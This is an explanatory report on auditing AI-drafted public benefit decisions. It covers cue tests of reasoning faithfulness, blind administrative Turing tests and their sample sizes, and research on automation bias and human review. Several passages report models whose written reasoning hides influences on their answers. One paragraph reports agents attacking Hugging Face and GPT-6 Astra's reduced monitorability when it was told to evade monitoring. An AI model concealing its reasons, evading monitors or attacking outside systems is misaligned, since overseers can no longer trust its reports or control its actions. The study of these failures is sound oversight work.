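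In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) reports an exploratory audit of two chat models and a second study, with its plan fixed in advance, of five chat systems and one evaluator. The effect of an argument's source depended on what the argument said, so the models were not just adding a fixed bonus for sources they favoured. Loi also argues against a rule that models should always ignore the source, because who makes a claim can be relevant evidence. A tester therefore has to decide which details are irrelevant before testing. Under section 87, that is easy for the parent's sex but harder for the source of a medical letter, which may be a specialist or a family doctor.

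### What experiments on explanations have found

Most research on faithfulness uses the cue test, usually with multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted models' answers on a range of reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six types of hint to test models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is a poor sign of honesty.

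Young repeated the design with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six types, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those they could have changed. The share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints about what the user believed, which most resemble the team leader's note, the average was 53.9%.

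These figures depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between the reasoning texts and the final answers was larger. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A decision letter corresponds to the final answer, so Parent A would usually see the text that is less likely to mention an outside influence.

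*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Among models with full sets of trials, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time.

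The 20.7% can't be compared with Young's rates, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had less reason to mention it. The 99.4% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked about it, and a model could find it there whether or not it had affected the answer. When Mehta told models in advance to report any hints, they mentioned every real one but also reported hints in 68.2% of control trials that contained none. A caseworker therefore can't rely on the chatbot's silence about the team leader's note, or on a "yes" when asked whether the note influenced the draft.

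Legal experiments also test whether the authority a model cites affects its verdict. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave models the facts of human rights cases and asked whether they showed a violation of the article protecting private and family life. They then asked about the same facts under the article banning torture and inhuman treatment. Across six models with 30 cases each, changing the article changed the verdict in 31% to 59% of cases. Rewording the question without changing the article, which they tested on five of the models, changed the verdict in 14% to 23% of cases. Yet the models' reasoning named the article they were asked about at least 80% of the time.

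The gap between naming an article and responding to it does not prove that the reasoning was false, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their choice of legal rule in at most 21.7% of cases. Keeping the same rule may have been correct, since the surrounding text still described the legal point. The samples were small and the models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the best current systems. The analyst can still use the method. If a draft cites the real ruling 23-17, the analyst can remove it from the prompt and see whether the refusals change.

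Other researchers alter the reasoning itself to test whether the answer depends on it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models on sentiment and mathematics tasks. For general-purpose models, the answer depended on the removed sentence less than 18% of the time. It did so more often for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

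Most of the evidence on models on sale in autumn 2026 comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its recent tests, though less of it in more powerful models, while OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra is less faithful than a previous model in some scenarios. No leading developer publishes a full set of tests, which would combine cues, changes to the reasoning and paraphrases, because each detects a different failure.

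### Why displayed reasoning is still useful evidence

An explanation can be imperfect and still help someone predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose descriptions differed in one or two details. The model under test decided the first case and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

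gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence against the view that a model is no better placed than an outsider to explain its own answers, although both only generate text.

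Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. As with the mother and father in Parent A's file, the stated principle failed once an unmentioned detail changed. But Mayne and colleagues generated only one answer per case, so ordinary variation between answers may account for some of the misleading explanations.

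Displayed reasoning is better for confirming an influence on the answer than for ruling one out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team leader's note affects half of all drafts, and that a mention of it appears in the reasoning for 60% of the affected drafts and 2% of the unaffected ones. If a reviewer sees a mention, the probability that the note affected the draft rises from 50% to 97%, but if she sees none, it falls only to 29%. Reading the reasoning is therefore worth a few minutes, but she can't conclude that the note had no effect just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

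AI companies rely on the same kind of evidence to supervise their own systems. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught their July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face if the monitor had been running. But this evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability, meaning how well its reasoning reveals problematic behaviour, is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it hides its reasons when it drafts a letter. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core research goal, and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts feared other companies would extend Astra's design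 until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

### What an office can test

The analyst's test works only if she can rerun the system that wrote the letter, and often she can't. The supplier may have replaced the model between the refusal in May and the complaint in September, in which case she would be testing a different model. A chat window may also add hidden instructions, earlier conversations or search results that the saved prompt does not contain. Companies rarely give outsiders the full reasoning text, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models.

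A test can detect the effect of a detail, such as the family's address, only if someone varies that detail. Details can also matter in combination, for example if the parent's sex affects the result only when the treatment is short. Testing every combination of ten details with two versions each requires 1,024 files, or 102,400 runs at 100 per file. An analyst therefore has to choose which details to vary, and the sensible choices are the grounds stated in the letter, the characteristics that discrimination law protects and anything in the prompt that hints at a preferred outcome.

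Slosser and Olsen argue that people reconstruct their reasons too, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that different people explain the same decision differently. A municipality could test its caseworkers by giving a random half of them Parent A's file with a mother as the applicant and the other half the same file with a father. It would learn about the group but very little about any one caseworker, because she would remember the file if she were shown it 100 times. A chatbot starts afresh in each new conversation, so the municipality can run the same file 100 times, at little cost. The municipality also has more reason to test a prompt it uses for every claim, because an effect of the parent's sex could recur in all of them.

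## Comparing human and machine decisions blind: Turing and reverse Turing tests

Rerunning Parent A's file with small changes shows which details affect the chatbot's answer, but not whether the chatbot drafts better decisions than a caseworker. To test that, an office can have both draft the same decision and give the drafts to a reader who doesn't know which one is the chatbot's.

### Turing's test and its reversals

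Such comparisons are modelled on a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and then has to say which one is the machine. If she can't, the machine passes. Eliot (2020) points out in *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* that an interrogator could toss a coin. She would be wrong half the time, and the machine would then pass without having shown anything. One round therefore proves little, and testers have to repeat the game and count how often the machine passes.

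The term "reverse Turing test" has no settled meaning. In one version, a person tries to pass as a machine. Eliot connects this with a software technique called the Wizard of Oz, in which a developer secretly answers users' messages to learn what they want from a program. A municipality could use the technique to find out what parents would ask a benefits chatbot, but it would not show whether a decision is sound.

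In another version, the interrogator has to pick out the human instead of the machine. Eliot notes that this hardly changes anything, because identifying one also identifies the other. The difference does matter if both texts might come from a machine, which can easily happen in an office where caseworkers use chatbots.

In some Turing tests, a machine judges whether the user is human. CAPTCHAs, the web-form puzzles that ask visitors to read distorted letters, are one example, and the T in the name stands for Turing. They can affect who gets a decision, since a disabled parent who can't solve the puzzle may be unable to apply online, but they don't help anyone check the decision.

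The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger ask in *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018) whether technology has led people to behave like simple machines, for instance when they click "I agree" under contracts they haven't read. A caseworker who signs every draft she gets does something similar, so their question applies directly to public decisions.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski suggested in 2023 that a chatbot's apparent intelligence may reflect the intelligence of the person questioning it. This matters when comparing human and machine drafts, because the machine's draft also depends on whoever wrote the prompt. In *Judging AI* (2025), the federal judge Xavier Rodriguez describes using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, to draft an opinion on one free speech claim in a large Texas election case. Only two or three of the draft's 12 pages were relevant. He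 concluded that judges need to know a case well to write a useful prompt, and his next prompt specified the parties, the headings and the facts he wanted. A blind reader of the first draft would have been judging his prompt as well as the model.

### The administrative Turing test, step by step

Olsen, Slosser and colleagues proposed the administrative Turing test in *What's in the Box?* (2019) to check that machine-assisted decisions meet the standard of reasons that the law already sets for people. The authority first selects some of its cases, perhaps 10%, and has both a caseworker and a machine draft a decision for each. If Parent A's claim is selected, the office will have two letters about the same girl, which it can put into a standard format so that headings and phrasing don't reveal which is which.

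Both letters go to a senior official who doesn't know their origin. She bases the final decision on the draft that decides the case and explains the result to Parent A more convincingly, and then signs the decision. The signed decision becomes part of the machine's training data, so later drafts should come closer to what the official accepts.

This last step fits the technology of 2019 better than today's. Olsen and colleagues had in mind an algorithm that an authority trains on its own past decisions. A municipality that rents a chatbot usually doesn't retrain it, but it can add the signed letter to a collection that the chatbot searches before drafting. The effect is similar, because the next draft will tend to resemble the letters in the collection.

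Another difficulty is keeping AI out of the human draft. Eliot thinks the person in a legal Turing test probably needs a computer but should have only limited access to AI. The comparison makes little sense if she uses the same AI she is being compared with. The caseworker who drafts Parent A's letter for the test would have to work without the chatbot, and a municipality whose staff use one every day can't assume that she will.

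### Telling the drafts apart or choosing between them

The proposal contains two different tests. The introduction to a later version describes a test that allows a machine's decision only when a human cannot immediately tell it from a person's. In the proposed procedure, however, the official only chooses the more convincing draft, without having to say which one came from the machine.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the machine always lists the conditions in section 87 and connects each one to a fact in the file, and the caseworkers never do. The official would always recognise the machine's draft, and she might rightly prefer it. Under the rule in the introduction, the office could not use the machine, because its drafts are recognisably better. Now suppose both drafts wrongly treat one year as the minimum length of an illness. The official can't tell them apart, so the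 machine passes, but Parent A gets a wrong refusal whichever draft she picks.

An office can ask an official both questions about every pair of drafts, as long as she chooses a draft before she guesses where each came from. Her choices are the main result, and her guesses show whether the blinding worked. If she identifies most of the machine drafts, her choices may partly reflect her opinion of machines.

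How well blinding works seems to vary a lot. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts of academic writing. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, where guessing would give about 50%. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four reviewers of research proposals did better, recognising 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human ones, while two AI reviewers made no mistakes.

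A municipality could therefore show its reformatted drafts to a strong model first. If the model can still distinguish the human drafts from the AI drafts, some clues remain, and an official who reads dozens of pairs may learn to spot them. Some clues should stay, however. If the caseworker phoned the school and her draft quotes the attendance record, this may reveal that a person wrote it, but it is also a good reason to prefer her draft.

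### How many pairs an office needs

Suppose the official reads 100 pairs and correctly identifies the machine's draft in 60. Guessing would give 50 on average, and the probability that it would give a result at least ten away from 50, in either direction, is about 0.06 (the two-sided *p*-value). This is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so 60 correct answers are not quite enough to rule out guessing by that standard, though 61 would be. The 95% confidence interval for her true rate of correct answers is about 50% to 70%.

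The office might be tempted to report that the official could not tell the drafts apart. But if her true rate is 60%, a test with 100 pairs has only a 46% chance of giving a statistically significant result, so it will miss her ability more often than it finds it. For an 80% chance, the office needs roughly

*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

pairs. The 0.1 is the gap between 60% and 50%. The 0.5 and 0.49 are the standard deviations of a single answer at a true rate of 50% and 60%, while 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% chance. An authority that double-drafts 10% of its cases would have to receive 1,940 applications to collect that many pairs.

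Smaller tests are easier for a machine to pass. With 20 pairs, even an official who is right 70% of the time will, more often than not, get a result that isn't statistically significant. A supplier who wants its product to look human therefore has a reason to keep the trial small.

To show that the official can't tell the drafts apart, an office has to decide beforehand how large a difference from chance (50%) it will ignore. If it chooses five percentage points and she identifies 200 of 400 pairs correctly, the confidence interval runs from about 45% to 55%, so the office can reasonably say that any ability she has is small. A very low score doesn't show that she can't tell the drafts apart. An official who is right in only 30 of 100 pairs can distinguish them well but attributes them to the wrong authors, perhaps because she assumes that the better-written letter must be a colleague's.

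All these figures describe one official. Her successor may be much better at recognising the machine's decisions, so an office that wants a general answer needs to test several readers.

### A randomly split caseload

Double drafting takes a lot of caseworkers' time because they still write a full letter for every case in the test. Olsen and colleagues' other model avoids this by giving each case only one draft. The authority randomly assigns perhaps 80% of cases to the machine and 20% to caseworkers. A person finalises and signs every decision, and all signed decisions go back into the machine's data.

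The human share is meant to keep the machine up to date. Suppose doctors begin to recognise a childhood illness that the municipality has never seen in a claim under section 87. A machine trained only on older decisions has no example of it, and one trained only on its own drafts will not produce a good example by itself. Caseworkers who hear about the illness from doctors and parents can write the first well-reasoned decisions, which the machine can then imitate.

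People also notice things outside the task. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions*, Schlegel describes a law clerk who saw that a case might be moot, meaning that the court no longer had a live dispute to decide. The AI tool had missed this because nobody had asked it about mootness. A municipal caseworker might similarly notice that Parent A should have applied for a different kind of help.

The random split also creates an experiment, although the paper doesn't present it mainly as one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 claims go to the machine and 200 to caseworkers, and that the office refuses 55% of the claims with machine drafts and 45% of the others. Because the split is random, harder cases are an unlikely explanation for the difference. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points, so the drafting method probably affects whether parents get the money.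 Someone would have to review a sample of claims from each group to find out whether the machine's drafts lead to too many refusals or the caseworkers' drafts to too few.

A split caseload is therefore better for learning how the machine changes outcomes, while double drafting is better for comparing the quality of two letters about the same child. An authority could use both, as Olsen and colleagues suggest.

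### What comparisons have found

Nobody seems to have published a trial of the administrative Turing test in a working authority. American courts may lack a place to run one. Lawfare argues that judges and their staff need a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where they can compare leading models and study the models' failures.

The closest published experiment may be a blind comparison of answers to law students' questions. In Salinas and colleagues (2026), 16 American law professors wrote 40 typical questions about contract law, answered them, and then judged 2,918 anonymised comparisons between human and LLM answers. They preferred the LLM answers about 75% of the time, and the LLMs performed about as well as the best of the professors. This is strong evidence that experts can prefer machine answers on a subject that requires judgement, at least when the answers are short.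 Expecting the same margin in a benefits office would be risky, because the quality of a letter there depends on a long file and on facts that somebody may still have to obtain.

Language models have done worse on longer texts. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports that leading models matched or beat past human pass marks on multiple-choice Indian law exams, but that none equalled a top candidate in long-form writing. They handled legal authorities imprecisely and didn't follow the structure that particular courts expect. Models have since improved, and a top candidate sets a much higher standard than an average caseworker, so an office can't assume that its own staff would write better than a current model.

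Rodriguez's informal comparison shows how easily such a contest becomes unfair. He asked an intern and the AI tool to summarise evidence on how Texans vote from their cars. The tool drew on several witnesses and took seconds. The intern took much longer and used one witness's testimony from a single day, because that was all Rodriguez had asked for. Rodriguez found the intern's version more focused and better suited to a draft opinion, but he knew who had written it. He was right, though, to test the tool's drafting only after his court had published its own findings, because the tool's text could not then have influenced them.

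**Judges and GPT-4o.** Some researchers compare decisions instead of texts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. Across four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or did not. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had done in the same experiment, and Posner and Saran could not prompt it to behave more like the judges. Only about eight judges saw each version, so their results are fairly uncertain.

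The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. In another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner does not conclude that the models are better judges. He said that students are also strict about rules, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges.

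The answer probably depends on the decision. Section 87 contains no condition about how likeable a parent is, so a caseworker who pays more to pleasant applicants is making a mistake that GPT-4o apparently wouldn't make. But whether an illness is serious depends on the details of a child's life, and applying rules strictly doesn't determine how to weigh those details.

These tests were not blind, because nobody had to guess who wrote what, but they suggest a limit on what a blind reader can detect. Posner also said that AI opinions can be hard to distinguish from human ones, so someone reading a single GPT-4o opinion might not realize that a machine wrote it. But the difference from the judges becomes clear when someone changes the facts and compares many decisions. An office can make the same comparison by giving caseworkers and the chatbot several versions of a file, as in the test with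 a mother and a father.

### Telling the official from the machine

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) distinguishes research that compares AI with people from research on what people decide after AI has advised them. The administrative Turing test compares a machine's draft with a person's, but in practice Parent A receives a letter that an official signed after reading the machine's draft. Dyevre reviews the evidence on pretrial release and sentencing and finds that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. However, those tools mostly produce risk scores, which, unlike a draft, a judge can't sign and issue as a judgment.

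Frischmann and Selinger's question suggests a different test for the office, which is whether anyone can tell the decisions an official signs from the ones the machine would have sent on its own. Olsen and colleagues do not propose this test, and no published study seems to have tried it on officials. The nearest research, *Who's Your Judge?* (2025), examines whether LLM judgments can be detected, but these judgments are evaluations, such as scores for how helpful an answer is, and the study compares them with people's judgments.

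The office could run the test by saving each machine draft before the official opens it. A colleague would later read either the saved draft or the signed letter and guess which it was. If she can't tell, the official has changed very little.

The official may still have spent an hour checking the file and found nothing to correct. An official who rewrites every opening sentence and adds her phone number will be easy to tell from the machine, even if she never opens a hospital letter. The office should therefore compare outcomes and reasons, and ignore edits that affect neither.

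Even agreement on outcomes is ambiguous. In this invented example, three officials each decide 100 claims after seeing the machine's recommendation to grant or refuse.

| | Anna | Birgit | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's right answers | 95 | 80 | 95 |
| Right answers she rejected | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Machine's wrong answers | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong answers she followed | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Decisions that match the machine's | 95 | 95 | 95 |
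| Right decisions | 100 | 85 | 90 |

Anna, Birgit and Clara each agree with the machine 95% of the time. Anna corrects every mistake it makes. Birgit has a worse machine and follows it in 15 of the 20 cases it gets wrong. Clara disagrees as often as Anna does, but only when the machine is right, so she would have got more cases right by signing everything unread. An office that checks only how often they agree with the machine can't tell them apart, and might even mistake Clara's disagreements for good independent judgment.

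As in measuring over-reliance, only cases with known answers, such as checked old files or drafts with planted errors, can show whether people are deferring to the machine or agreeing with it because it is usually right. Even these cases don't show whether the machine was right for a good reason. Rodriguez and his AI tool both applied strict scrutiny, American courts' most demanding standard for reviewing a law. He suspected that the tool had picked it only because the plaintiffs, who argued for it, had filed more briefs than the other side. If he was right, the tool could well have chosen the wrong standard in a case where the other side filed more.

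### Objections to the test

The official picks the more convincing draft, which may not be the correct one, and LLMs are good at writing convincing text. Suppose that in a trial of 100 claims, both drafts are right in 70, only the caseworker's is right in 12, only the machine's is right in 8, and neither is right in 10. The official's choice matters in the 20 claims where only one draft is right. If polish leads her to pick the machine's draft three times in four, regardless of its merits, she chooses correctly in 3 of the 12 claims and 6 of the 8. That gives 79 right decisions, fewer than the 82 the caseworker would have got alone. An official who always recognised the better draft would get 90.

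Olsen and colleagues would answer that the official does more than vote. She is an experienced civil servant who finalises the text and is responsible for it, and Parent A can challenge the result. This is reasonable if she checks the sources, facts and reasons in both drafts before comparing them. But blinding does not make her check, and reading two letters instead of one may leave her less time to do so.

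Replacing her with a second machine would save the time but make the problem worse. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and an automated judge compared literature reviews by people and by AI systems. The experts ranked the human drafts first. The automated judge's ratings for overall usefulness, expressed as Elo scores like those used for chess players, were 310 for the human drafts and 2490 for GPT-5.2's. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that large means the human draft would almost never win. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) also compared human and automated judgments, using models' answers to a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o marked the written work more generously than the human examiners did. It came fairly close to their marks on style and language, and went wrong mainly on legal substance.

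**Both drafts can contain the same error.** In the invented trial, both drafts were wrong in ten claims. If the caseworker and the machine made mistakes independently, both would be wrong in only about four (0.18 × 0.22 ≈ 0.04). Shared errors are more common here because both may misread the same ambiguous hospital letter, or may have learned the same mistake from the office's old decisions. The official also has the least reason to suspect an error in these claims, because her two drafts agree.

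The paper partly anticipates this by requiring that the machine learn from a large collection of decisions that are generally correct and well reasoned. That condition looks hard to meet for Danish decisions on lost earnings, given how many legal defects the appeals board found in them. Because the comparison can't reveal a mistake that everyone in the office makes, a municipality would have to check its archive before training anything on it, or use only decisions that independent lawyers have approved.

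**Machine drafts shape later drafts.** Olsen and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm increasingly learns from itself if it is trained on decisions it drafted, and that if it stops learning, it becomes out of date on the law. They propose keeping a steady supply of human drafts and having a person finalise every decision.

The remedy depends on those people staying independent. Suppose the official signs a few convincing refusals that wrongly require an illness to last at least a year. The refusals enter the collection, and the chatbot then repeats the rule more often. Caseworkers also look up earlier decisions, according to the paper, so the rule will soon appear in the human drafts too. The test then compares two letters with the same error, and whichever one the official chooses adds that error to the collection again. An office can slow this down by recording which signed decisions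 began as machine drafts and leaving them out of the collection until someone outside the team has checked them.

**Applicants may not trust the result.** The Verfassungsblog post concedes that the test satisfies a legal requirement but may not satisfy the person affected. Someone may accept a standard explanation from a person who seems fair but reject the same words from a machine. The post also accepts that applicants might not learn how the office produced their decision. But only the official has to be blind, and only until she signs, so the office can then look up which draft she used and tell Parent A.

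## Making human review effective

Even if Parent A learns which draft the official chose, she can't tell whether anybody checked it, because she sees only a signature. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, gives the example of two analysts who get the same machine draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. If both sign, their readers can't tell which analyst checked the draft.

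### Why people sign drafts they haven't checked

The most obvious reason is lack of time. A caseworker with 30 files and a seven-hour day has 14 minutes for each, too little to read a long medical record and search for rulings that the draft leaves out. Habit makes this worse. If 95 of every 100 drafts are sound, a caseworker who signs them all unread is right 95 times and may never hear about the other five unless somebody appeals.

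Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. A caseworker who rejects a draft has to write another letter and perhaps defend her decision to her manager. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores calls about possible child neglect. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating a call with a very high risk score, but not to follow the program's recommendation.

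A draft can also determine what the reviewer looks for. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh's guidelines for AlgorithmWatch, gives the example of an official who asks for the best approach to reducing urban traffic congestion. One answer takes "best" to mean most efficient and recommends congestion pricing, while another takes it to mean fairest and recommends public transport. An official who receives one answer may check every fact in it and never think of the other. Similarly, a draft refusal about how long an illness will last leads the caseworker to check the duration in the consultant's letter rather than look at the application, in which Parent A described her daughter's bad nights.

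A quick approval is sometimes justified when the reviewer already knows the answer. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, recounts how the British judge Colin Birss put a ChatGPT summary of an area of law into a judgment. Birss explained that he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same paragraph himself. He could check the summary just by reading it. A judge new to the subject would have needed to do research, but the judgment would look the same from either judge.

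### Green's critique and the replies

Many laws and policies rely on a human reviewer to catch a machine's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents and found almost no evidence that reviewers can do this. Some policies restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an authority can comply by having a person sign off. Others let officials override the machine, but research suggests that people often do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, frequently detained defendants whom a risk score recommended for release. A third group requires "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

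Green also points to a problem that training can't fully solve. Authorities usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff in some respect, then ask the same staff to catch its errors, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green mainly argues that promising human review makes people accept systems they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't make the score more accurate. He wants agencies to justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence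 that staff can oversee it, and to get public approval before using it.

The best evidence that human reviewers can catch a program's errors comes from Allegheny County, where a technical glitch gave staff some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the county introduced the program. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest, so they seem to have noticed many cases in which the program understated the risk. They did less well with false alarms, investigating 57% of the calls that the glitch had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all calls marked that way.

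These workers could still open the original records, which often contained the correct information, and they had learned to make decisions before the program existed. A municipality could lose both advantages. A caseworker who has only edited chatbot drafts may not notice what a draft leaves out.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts that reviewers are fallible but would keep them. Democracies have long designed institutions on the assumption that officials may fail, for example by using twelve jurors instead of one. Laux would do the same with oversight by testing reviewers, rotating auditors and having several people make some decisions. He agrees with Green that an authority should produce evidence that its reviewers are effective, but warns that this evidence is harder to interpret when people disagree about which decisions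 are fair.

So the two disagree less about what an authority should do than about how much that will achieve. Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions, which are harder to verify than drafted letters, so his pessimism applies only partly to letters. But his demand for evidence applies fully, so an authority that defends its chatbot by saying a caseworker signs every letter should be able to say how many faults its caseworkers catch.

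### When an explanation helps the reviewer

A natural remedy is to have the machine explain its answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) reports a pilot study of this in which people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. All three groups of 50 people saw a model's answer and its confidence. One group also saw highlights on the words supporting that answer, and another saw highlights on the words supporting either answer. Neither kind of highlighting significantly improved overall accuracy. Highlighting only the words that supported the model's answer helped slightly when the model was right, but made people more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

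Bansal and colleagues' main study covered beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the American law school admission test, with about 100 people per condition in the review tasks. They chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each had a fair chance of correcting the other. They made similar observations in this study, and explanations written by human experts did not solve the problem.

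In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path ran through a wall.

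The path made no notable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to check and when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on whether it makes checking easier than redoing the work. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reaches much the same view from earlier studies, and adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. In Parent A's case, a link from "eight months" to the sentence in the consultant's letter would let the caseworker see in seconds that the sentence is about treatment. A paragraph on why the illness isn't serious would not help in the same way, because she would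 have to read the whole file to find out what the paragraph omits. Mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because every wrong path crossed a visible wall, while a wrong legal argument may contain no such visible sign of error.

The technology in these experiments is now outdated, because none used a chatbot that writes whole letters. There is less evidence, though it is newer, about people checking LLM work. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, published in 2026, in which consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than consultants without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have had little to lose by not checking.

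Lijo's own experiment tested an AI reviewer, so it isn't direct evidence about people. The reviewer checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures from company filings. It missed no wrong figures when Lijo told it the drafter's true error rate. When he told it a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs. An office could run a similar test with caseworkers by telling half of them how often its chatbot is wrong.

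### Changing how the reviewer works

Warning staff about automation bias is easy but probably has little effect. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's answers. The other options change what the caseworker sees or what she has to do before she signs.

A reviewer can record her own view before she opens the draft. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of this approach. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, helped by a simulated AI that recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Taken together, these three designs reduced over-reliance from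 64% to 48%.

When the AI was wrong, people chose the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with the three designs and 49% without any AI. The designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes, and they didn't raise accuracy across all questions. The pooled figures also don't show that deciding before seeing the suggestion works better than waiting for it.

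For Parent A's claim, the caseworker could note for each condition in section 87 whether it is met and which document shows this. If the draft then differs from her notes, she has a specific conflict to resolve. Helming and Marsh similarly recommend that officials doing policy work list the people affected and the main trade-offs before consulting a chatbot.

Another design gives her a list of the passages in the file that bear on each condition, with page numbers, but doesn't recommend an outcome. Green considers such tools promising but wants further evaluation. The result at Allegheny also suggests that access to original records matters. But a list can leave out the school's attendance record as easily as a draft can, and a tidy list may discourage her from opening the file. This design therefore suits short files best, because she can quickly compare the list with the rest of the file.

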